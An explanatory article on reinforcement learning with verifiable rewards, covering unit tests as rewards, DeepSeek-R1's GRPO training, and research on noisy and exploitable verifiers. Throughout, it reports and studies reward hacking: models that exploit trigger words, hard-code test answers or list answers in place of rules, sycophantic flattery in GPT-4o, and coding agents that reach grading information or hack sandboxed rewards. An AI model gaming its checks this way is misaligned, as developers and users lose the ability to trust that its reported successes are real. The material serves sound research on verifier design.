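# Verifiable Rewards in AI Training: Unit Tests for Code and Physical Measurements of Materials

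## What a reward does in training and what makes it checkable

Reinforcement learning trains a machine-learning model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. Engineers have applied the method to video games, self-driving and chip design, and since late 2024 it has been a main stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

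Much of the recent growth relies on verifiable rewards, which a fixed check computes from the result without relying on a person's or another model's judgment. For a computer program, the usual check is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. For an alloy, a laboratory can pull a piece until it breaks and record the force. The test results or the measured force can then serve as the reward. The two kinds of check differ greatly in price, speed, and how they go wrong.

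### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. One complete attempt is a rollout, and whatever turns a rollout into a reward is the verifier. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, describes a simple loop that samples several answers to each of many questions, shifts the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) towards the correct answers, and repeats with the same questions. A training run may revisit a small set of questions hundreds or thousands of times. Rewards make the model do more consistently what it already does occasionally, without anyone showing it how to solve the task.

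So the loop needs rollouts that differ in their scores. If every rollout on a task passes, or every one fails, the common algorithms have nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that task. Early in 2026, Barber and Denain, writing for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At 64 rollouts per task, one pass over a thousand tasks requires 64,000 rewards, so the price of each reward matters a great deal.

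### Why the reward is nearly always a proxy

Developers can seldom score what they actually want, so they reward a measurable substitute, called a proxy. An old case from public health shows what can happen when a proxy is rewarded.

In 1902 the French colonial authorities in Hanoi feared that rats would bring plague into the city. They offered a bounty for dead rats, then realised they did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall, and paid about a penny for each tail instead. Thousands of tails came in. The historian Michael Vann recounts in Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018) that officials took about three months to discover live rats without tails outside the city. They then found rat farms in the suburban villages and a black market that carried rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam.

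The authorities wanted a city without plague. Dead rats were a proxy for that, and tails were a proxy for dead rats that was easier to count but one step further from the disease. A tail from a living rat was a false positive, a wrong result that the verifier accepts. A rat killed in a sewer where the catcher could not reach the body would have been a false negative, a right result that the verifier rejects. The farms were an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. They also did harm that a few stray false positives would not have, because the authorities were now paying people to breed rats.

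The term has the same sense in AI. In 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, described reward hacking as a model converging on unintended solutions that receive a high reward. NIST counts a solution as cheating on a test of an AI model if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. "Cheating" in this literature therefore need not imply a wish to deceive. Training makes any rewarded behaviour more likely.

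Economists know the pattern as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Under Goodhart's law, the model gets better at earning the reward even on new examples, but the reward is a poor measure of what the training was meant to improve.

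The law covers several mechanisms, two of which matter most for rewards. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, illustrates the milder one with a basketball team that drafts its players by height alone. Height and skill do not correlate perfectly, so the tallest recruits will on average disappoint. The other mechanism appears when the search is strong enough to leave the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. A weak search may never leave that range, so a proxy can look sound in every trial and then fail under stronger training.

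The team behind Alibaba's Qwen models regards reward hacking as the unavoidable result of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), however, argue in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that the effect depends on how the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is distributed. In their example of over-optimisation, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, which means that very large errors are rare but not negligibly so. A hard search for the highest score then tends to find those errors. A measure that is slightly wrong everywhere may therefore be safer than one that is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong.

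### Judges, models of judges, and fixed checks

For many tasks, only people can judge the output. Nobody can write a formula that scores an explanation of opportunity cost for clarity and helpfulness, but people can read two explanations and choose the better one, which they find much easier than writing a good one. Collecting these preferences is expensive. Lambert estimates that one human preference in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars. A small contract with a data supplier costs about $500,000, and the data is typically delivered over six weeks.

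Developers therefore collect a limited number of judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It can score as many answers as training requires. In a variant, an existing AI model supplies the judgements instead of people, at less than a cent each. But a reward model also learns to reward whatever happened to accompany quality in its examples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an illustration. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. A public example was an update to GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in April 2025, that would endorse nearly anything a user said, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the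 training run had looked healthy on the company's own metrics.

A fixed check needs no judge. If a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it must put its final answer in a marked place, and a line of code compares that answer with 77. If it is asked for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, it must write a program that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. Lambert was part of the group that coined the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and recalls that they first meant to call it learning from "ground truth" rewards. They changed the name because a coding problem has many correct solutions, so a solution is checked by a procedure rather than compared with a single true answer.

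The Fibonacci example also shows the limit of the procedure, since a program that merely stores those three answers passes all three tests. Lambert writes that most developers use no learned reward model in mathematics and code, because models there are robust to over-optimisation. But the task builders Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that a grader takes "many many iterations" to get right. Running a check may cost almost nothing, but the interviewees said that preparing one task costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. The firm Mechanize estimates that developers then spend around $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a badly made task can waste more money in training than it cost to prepare.

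### What makes a task checkable

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei points out that some answers are much easier to check than to find, while others are much harder. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits people. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases does the same for a program.

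According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five conditions for verifiability. People must agree on what a good solution is (objective truth). A check must take seconds (speed), and many checks must be able to run at once (scalability). The verdict must match the quality of the solution as closely as possible (low noise). It should also be easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better (continuous reward). Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, fail the last condition because each answer is either right or wrong. Wei's remedy is to average over many examples. A coding task can also give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

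Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks researchers have proposed were easy to check, and AI has solved most of them. This fits the law but is a weak test of it. As Wei also notes, it is hard for a benchmark to become popular if it is hard to check, so there are few such benchmarks for comparison. A better argument for the law is that a reward that is quick, informative and easy to obtain allows many training steps with a lot of signal in each. Wei thinks this speed of iteration explains why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

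The five conditions describe a check as it stands before anyone trains against it. The Qwen team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, asks in addition how the check holds up afterwards. Its scheme has three dimensions. Scalability asks whether developers can produce the signal cheaply in the quantity that training needs. Faithfulness is the share of the user's real intent that the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the verdicts stay right on unusual and hostile inputs, and under pressure from a model that keeps improving. In the team's assessment the usual verifiers each manage two of the three:

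| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | yes | only a thin layer of intent | relatively |
| Language model as judge | yes | yes | no |
| Human expert | no | yes | yes |

The table's entries are broad. GPT-4o's flattery came from a process that included human preferences, and a rushed human reviewer can also be fooled. But the table shows why developers of coding models rely on tests and then spend so much effort strengthening them.

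Both lists reduce to three questions for comparing very different verifiers: how much time and money one reward takes, how clearly it separates a better result from a worse one, and how it could rise without the result getting any better. In Wei's list, speed and scalability fall under the first question, and objective truth and continuous reward fall under the second. In the Qwen team's list, faithfulness and robustness fall under the third, where most of the problems arise.

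For materials, the questions concern three properties: strength, ductility and toughness. Strength can mean yield strength, the stress (force per unit of area) at which a material begins to deform permanently, or tensile strength, the highest stress it bears before it breaks. Ductility is how far the material stretches before it breaks. Toughness is its resistance to breaking, measured as the energy it absorbs or as its resistance to crack growth. All three are measured on a continuous scale, so they can rank candidates more finely than a pass or fail result can. But engineers need more than any one of these properties. Treatments that make a metal stronger often make it less ductile, so a reward for strength alone could rise while the alloy became too brittle to use.

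### Noise and gaps

Wei's "low noise" condition combines two kinds of error that affect training very differently and that measurement science has long distinguished. JCGM, the international committee responsible for the field's vocabulary, defines random error, or noise, as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements. Systematic error is the part that stays constant or changes predictably. Its effect on training depends on whether the policy can cause it, and a repeatable error that the policy can find and exploit is a gap.

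Noise weakens the signal without bending it. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 20% of wrong attempts and wrongly rejects 20% of right ones, purely at random. A right attempt then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. Training has a difference of 0.6 to work with, where a perfect verifier would give it 1. In general the difference is

J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate).

While J is above zero, the model should still learn, but more slowly. At zero, right and wrong attempts receive the same reward on average, so the model has nothing to learn from. Below zero, wrong attempts receive more reward on average, so training favors them.

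Experiments partly support this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when they flipped 30%, which the formula does not predict. In a study of code generation, false positives did more harm than false negatives. With J held at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

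Gaps behave differently. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a perfect verifier could check, and deliberately put gaps in that verifier for some runs. In one run it accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", right or wrong. In another the word was "python". Training ended at 85.6% accuracy with the perfect verifier, levelled off at 64.3% with "Certainly", and ended at 0.6% with "python".

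The two words had different effects because of what the models wrote with them. Models trained on "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, though they had little more reward to gain from doing it better. Models trained on "python" began writing a short piece of Python-like code followed by an invented output, so the reward was now reinforcing a habit that made their answers wrong. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one model gave about −33.05.

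Systematic false negatives did much less damage because a model can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in English, models learned to answer in Chinese. False positives for near misses did more harm. By about the fiftieth step, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so almost every rollout earned the full reward and improvement stalled.

Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier's error rate, measured before training, is a poor guide to whether a developer can trust it. A verifier with a very low false positive rate at the start could still cause total collapse, because the policy went on to produce the trigger for those false positives more and more often. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted wrong answers on both sides of the right one caused only a plateau, while a lopsided version that made strictly fewer errors caused collapse.

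These results come from planted errors, small models and a single kind of arithmetic. The wider field is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. But accidental gaps have produced the same result. In one study, the verifier was a language model that wrongly accepted phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and after training against it, 94% of the outputs read "Thought Process:". In another, the judge sometimes approved an empty answer, and half of the ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers.

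Repeating a test reduces noise but doesn't close a gap. If the errors in a strength test are random and independent, averaging four specimens halves the typical error, but running the same flawed unit test four times gives the same wrong verdict each time. A testing machine can have a gap too. Suppose its software calculates stress by dividing the measured force by the specimen's area on the drawing instead of its actual area. A machine that reads 3% high on everything would still rank the alloys correctly, but this one would favour whichever process produced thicker specimens. A learner that controlled the process could then raise its reward by making the specimens even thicker, without changing the metal.

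## DeepSeek-R1: program tests as the source of reward

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Lambert names it and OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) as the first models to use verifiable rewards successfully. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built on the same base model, which has 671 billion weights. R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. R1 went through several further stages, some of which used written examples or learned reward models, so R1-Zero is the cleaner test of what fixed checks can do.

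The training questions covered mathematics, science, logic and programming. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists 17,000 competition-style programming problems and 8,000 bugs from real software projects.

### From a prompt to a reward

One competition problem in the supplement gives a word and a whole number k, and asks how many of the word's substrings (unbroken runs of letters) are "complete". A substring is complete if each of its letters occurs in it exactly k times and neighbouring letters are at most two places apart in the alphabet. For "igigee" and k = 2, the answer is 3: "igig", "ee" and the whole word. A test may contain up to 100,000 letters.

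In training, the policy receives the text of such a problem as its prompt and responds 16 times, each time writing its reasoning and then a program. The programs differ because each answer involves some random choice. One might examine every substring and run out of time, since a word of 100,000 letters has about five billion of them. A better one might use the fact that a complete substring's length must be a multiple of k, and at most 26k because the alphabet has only 26 letters. A third might omit the rule about neighbouring letters and still answer both sample inputs in the problem correctly, but for "aaee" and k = 2 it would count 3 complete substrings instead of 2.

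Each program then runs on inputs the policy has not seen, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no damage. Only the second program gives the right answers within the time limit.

The contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish their hidden tests, so DeepSeek made new ones for 7,655 of the sites' problems. It had an older model write programs that generate inputs, including awkward ones such as a single letter repeated 90,000 times. DeepSeek used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then kept the tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. The remaining tests can still miss kinds of mistakes that did not appear in those submissions.

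The reward for R1-Zero had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The format reward encouraged the policy to put its reasoning between a pair of tags.

DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these tasks because Guo and colleagues had observed that policies learn to exploit such models in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model takes more computing and complicates the process. In an example in the *Nature* supplement, a policy was trained against a learned model of helpfulness, and its reward rose over about 700 steps while its results on Codeforces problems got worse. R1 also had to write well and hold a conversation, so DeepSeek used learned rewards for it, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

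### Comparing the programs in a group

To turn rewards into changes in the weights, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from its earlier paper DeepSeekMath. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. The advantage of attempt i, with reward r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.

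Suppose 4 of the 16 programs pass and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing program has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If all 16 answers also earn the format reward, every reward and the mean rise by the same amount, so the advantages don't change.

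The training program then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. Lambert explains that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a passing answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

GRPO also limits how far the policy moves. It computes the ratio ρ of an answer's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones, then maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once a good answer's ratio passes the upper limit, raising it further does not increase the objective. GRPO also applies a small penalty when the policy drifts from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps.

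The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting but nearly matched it after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit is therefore that it needs less memory and tuning.

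The advantages depend on how many programs in the group pass:

| Programs passing, of 16 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none fail |

A success or failure that is rare in its group gets a large advantage, positive for a success and negative for a failure. But if all the programs pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

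How often a problem is useful therefore depends on its difficulty. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. At 2%, the lowest success rate that some of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept, the chance is 28%. At 25%, 99% of groups contain both passes and failures. A problem that the policy solves 99% of the time is as rarely useful as one that it solves 1% of the time, so a developer has to keep finding harder problems as the policy improves.

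### Credit for each test passed

An all-or-nothing reward ignores which tests each program passed, even though the sandbox records this. Partial credit could give the policy something to learn from when no program passes every test.

Graded rewards for code are older than R1. *CodeRL* (2022) gave −1.0 to a program that did not compile, −0.6 to one that crashed, −0.3 to one that ran but failed a test, and +1.0 to one that passed every test. It then subtracted the reward of a baseline program, which the model wrote by always choosing the most likely next token. GRPO uses the group's average reward in a similar way. *RLTF* (2023) added information about the type of error and its location in the code.

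The simplest form of partial credit is the share of tests passed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared it with the all-or-nothing reward on three small models, keeping everything else the same. With GRPO, their main model learned faster at first with partial credit, but the difference faded. By the end, the model solved 40.9% of new problems on the first attempt with partial credit and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. When the models had 16 attempts at each problem, partial credit led to a lower solve rate, 55.6% against 57.6%. A second model, Qwen3-4B, did worse with partial credit even on first attempts, solving 44.2% against 46.4%.

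In one of their examples, the task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each number in turn. It passed 84% of the tests, but the product grew so large that the program ran out of time on the rest. Another program used a more promising method but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. Partial credit can make the first program more likely and the second less likely, even though the second needs only a small repair.

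Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which no attempt had passed every test and had a language model sort the failed programs into promising and unpromising ones. On 57% of these problems, at least one unpromising program had a positive advantage while a promising one had a negative advantage. The sorting relies on a model's judgement, but it is consistent with a direct measurement on the same problems, in which a training step with partial credit hardly changed the probability of a known correct solution.

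*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also finds that rewarding the share of tests passed can work worse than rewarding only programs that pass every test, and traces the problem to the number of easy tests. For 53% of the problems in one training set, over 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that the model's programs passed each of them more than 80% of the time before training. A program can therefore beat its group's average by passing a few more easy tests, while progress on a hard one barely counts. The paper's method gives less weight to tests when many others are similarly difficult, gives more to tests that few programs pass, and keeps a separate reward for passing every test. It raised first-attempt success by up to 8.83 percentage points over the comparison methods.

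Li and colleagues had also tried weighting tests by difficulty, without success, but they set the weights before training. Wang and colleagues recalculate theirs as the policy improves, which may explain the different results. Without such corrections, the share of tests passed ranks unfinished programs poorly, even though it resembles the continuous reward in Wei's list of conditions.

### Five million rewards and their price

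R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, so the number of scored attempts was

10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800.

Only some of them were programs, between 1.1 and 1.5 million if code made up the same share of R1-Zero's questions as it did of the reasoning questions in the supplement.

The training used 512 GPUs, the specialised processors that run large models, for about 198 hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That comes to 3.8 cents per attempt. This covers generating the answer and updating the weights, but not the earlier training of the base model.

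The tests need only ordinary processors. Suppose that one processor core rents for 5 cents an hour and that a full set of tests takes 10 seconds to run on it. One reward then costs about 0.014 cents, less than a two-hundredth of the cost of the attempt, and scoring all 5.3 million attempts would cost about $740. A single human preference costs a dollar or more, enough to run the full set of tests about 7,200 times.

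The time the tests take matters more than the cost of renting the processors that run them. If all 512 GPUs waited one minute for test results, they would waste about $17, enough to pay for more than 120,000 of these test runs. DeepSeek therefore ran the tests in parallel with other work, so the GPUs kept generating answers while the sandbox tested finished programs.

### What the training achieved

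The clearest before-and-after result is in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. For code, Guo and colleagues' results allow a comparison with DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model that DeepSeek had already trained from the same base:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
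| LiveCodeBench (contest-style problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real projects) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (edits to code) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |

R1-Zero improved most on problems like the ones scored by hidden tests in training. It barely beat V3 at fixing bugs in real projects and did far worse than V3 at editing code. Poor instruction-following may partly explain the editing result, because that benchmark requires edits in a set format. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on a separate test of instruction-following, compared with 86.1% for V3.

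Several kinds of training raised R1's scores, but intermediate results show the effect of one stage of reinforcement learning with fixed checks. During that stage, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 57.5% to 63.5% and its Codeforces rating rose from 1534 to 1687.

Guo and colleagues say the gains on real projects were small because they did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, since checking a change to a large piece of software took so long.

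### From single programs to whole repositories

Developers have since extended the method to repositories, the collections of files that make up software projects. The bug-fixing tasks in R1's data already had the necessary form: a description of the fault, the faulty code, and unit tests, some or all of which fail. The policy has to change the code so that every test passes. In the newer systems, the policy works as an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns, and the rollout includes the whole session.

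*LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, gives each attempt its own sandbox and scores the result by running checks. The agent's work takes most of the time, and checking adds little on average, though a few checks are very slow. If a project's tests kept four processor cores busy for ten minutes, one reward would cost about 3.3 cents at the price assumed above, nearly as much as a whole attempt in R1-Zero's training. The system also hides the project's history and restricts network access, because agents had found shortcuts to the grading information.

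DeepSeek still uses GRPO. For the V4 models of April 2026, it trained separate expert models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained a single model to reproduce what they had learned (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The agents practised with real tools in a system that can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once (Hugging Face, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The largest V4 model solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with R1's 49.2%, though its base model was also larger. Cursor also trained its coding model with large-scale reinforcement learning (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

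By September 2026, training DeepSeek's next version required millions of sandboxes running at once. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes containing misbehaving agents as one of the main bottlenecks at that scale, because agents frequently tried to hack the reward or accidentally crashed the environment.

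## Wrong programs that pass: errors in test suites

A test suite runs a program on a few inputs, but the program has to work on all of them. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns true for leap years and false for other years. The tests expect true for 2024, false for 2023 and true for 2000. This program passes all three:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The leap-year program returns true for every year divisible by 4, so it is wrong about 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Whoever wrote the test for 2000 may have meant to check the century rule, but the program passes that test because 2000 is divisible by 400.

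The program is wrong for about 3 years in every 400. A test of one randomly chosen year would expose the error 0.75% of the time, and a suite of 100 random years would miss it 47% of the time. A single test of the year 1900 would expose it, but only someone who had thought of the mistake would know to add that test. Tests can't prove a program correct unless they cover every possible input, because a program could store the answers to all the tests, as in the Fibonacci example. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, which is too many to test.

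Engineers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Any single test gives the leap-year program 100% coverage. Coverage can reveal code that no test has run, but it can't reveal this program's fault, because the programmer left out a rule and coverage only counts lines that were written.

### What error rates mean for learning

With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the gap J between the average rewards of right and wrong programs can also be written as

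J = (true-positive rate) − (false-positive rate),

where the true-positive rate is the share of right programs that pass.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what J means for a model trained with GRPO. Let p be the probability that the policy writes a wrong program for a given problem. In their simplest model, p changes during training at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²,

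where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which GRPO divides. Everything on the right except J is positive while p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides whether wrong programs die out or take over.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. Their experiments on Python problems confirmed that learning changes direction at J = 0. But the noisy runs at J = 0.3 mentioned earlier still ended with lower accuracy than the clean run, so a developer with a fixed budget can lose accuracy. Milder noise does less harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random errors to the rewards of an 8-billion-weight model learning to code. Its average score stayed within about 1 point of clean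 training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%.

Even with a high J, most of the rewarded programs can be wrong. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and 5% of them are right. The suite accepts 98% of right programs and 10% of wrong ones, so J is 0.88. Of the 50 right programs, 49 pass. Of the 950 wrong ones, 95 pass. Only 49 of the 144 rewarded programs are right, or 34%. The share depends heavily on how often the policy succeeds:

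| Attempts that are right | Right programs passing, per 1,000 attempts | Wrong programs passing | Share of rewarded programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.8 | 99 | 9% |
| 5% | 49 | 95 | 34% |
| 25% | 245 | 75 | 77% |
| 50% | 490 | 50 | 91% |

When 5% of programs are correct, accepting every correct one would raise the share of passing programs that are correct only from 34% to 34.5%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise that share from 34% to 84%.

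If the errors are random, the policy can still learn from these rewards. Each wrong program that passes gets the same positive advantage as a right one that passes, but the other 855 wrong programs get a negative one. With GRPO's formula, the average advantage is about +2.38 for right programs and −0.13 for wrong ones.

But a fixed test suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time. Suppose all 95 false positives make one mistake that the suite never catches, like the missing century rule. Programs with that mistake then pass 100% of the time, while right programs pass 98% of the time, so training slightly favours the mistake. Programs with the mistake were also nearly twice as common as right ones to begin with. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, the most common one eventually crowds out the others. The training objective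 does not prevent this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines the objective as the average probability that the verifier accepts an answer, correct or not.

### Three tests against a hundred

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much harm such repeatable errors do. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, a later project that added about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained a small Qwen coding model on 250 exercises, rewarding it with the original tests in one version and only the extra tests in the other. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, with the same exercises, settings and computing. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the design and the criteria for judging it before collecting the data. One criterion was that accuracy on new problems should be less than 1.5 points lower with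 the original tests than with the extra ones.

Errors in the test suites led to a loss of 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but this did not measurably change ability. About 15% of the programs they rewarded failed the extra tests, and that share did not grow.

Many of those programs were acceptable. Zhang audited all 2,821 and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a faulty extra test or an input that the exercise ruled out. A larger suite can therefore introduce false negatives while removing false positives.

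Zhang also found that the untrained models already made the same mistakes, and training did not make those mistakes a larger share of what passed. When right and wrong programs in a group both pass, they receive the same advantage, so training does not favor one over the other. The mistakes were concentrated in a minority of exercises. On 77 exercises that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Sampling 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model was enough to predict which exercises would give false rewards, and repairing the 18 worst suites would have removed about half of those rewards.

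Two other small models gave similar results, and their false positives did not increase in longer runs of 800 steps. All three models had 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the exercises were short. The results might differ for a larger model, or for a mistake that passes the tests on many tasks.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that passes the verifier on many tasks. Each puzzle describes several trains and states which ones go east, and the model has to find a rule that explains the directions. If train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives the stated directions.

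An answer that states "train0 goes east" also passes, although it contains no rule and would be useless for a new train. Some coding agents tamper with the verifier, but here the model only submitted an answer that the verifier accepts.

Helff and colleagues expose such answers by checking every answer a second time on a renamed version of the puzzle. Train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the cars are also renamed, but colours and other properties stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train is called train0 any more. The model doesn't have to answer again. The check also catches lists written as rules, such as one from GPT-5 that classified a train as eastbound if it had any of several cars identified by name.

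On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 mini gave 59 shortcut answers at its high reasoning setting and none at its low setting. The smaller GPT-5 nano gave 184. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models gave none. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to training with verifiable rewards. But they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models known to have been trained with such rewards gave no shortcut answers.

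Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with the renamed check. With the original verifier, the rewarded score and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The rewarded score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

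Zhang looked for this growth and did not find it. The results probably differ because the false positives in MBPP depended on the details of particular exercises, while listing the trains earns a reward on every puzzle. Each success reinforces the same habit, so the policy can learn it as a general method.

### Errors in tests from real software

For repairs to real software, the hidden tests usually come from the project's own fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a training collection of this kind. They counted a passing repair as wrong only if two AI models judged it incorrect and a script then showed it had broken something that used to work. Of 1,854 passing repairs, 26.1% were wrong by this strict standard and another 37.3% were undetermined.

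The tests also rejected correct repairs in 55% of the 2,001 tasks examined. One task required a warning that a certain kind of input would no longer be supported. It did not specify the wording, but the hidden test accepted only the project's exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only that test. For those six attempts, the reward therefore depended on wording unrelated to the quality of the repair.

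The models that Egashira and colleagues trained could learn to avoid false negatives, but a model cannot learn to avoid them when the test requires a detail that is in neither the task nor the code. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-weight model on 512 original tasks and compared it with one trained on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Auditing raised scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the false positives made no further detectable difference to the scores. However, the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong repairs, so Zhang and colleagues could not tell from the scores whether the model was writing fewer of them.

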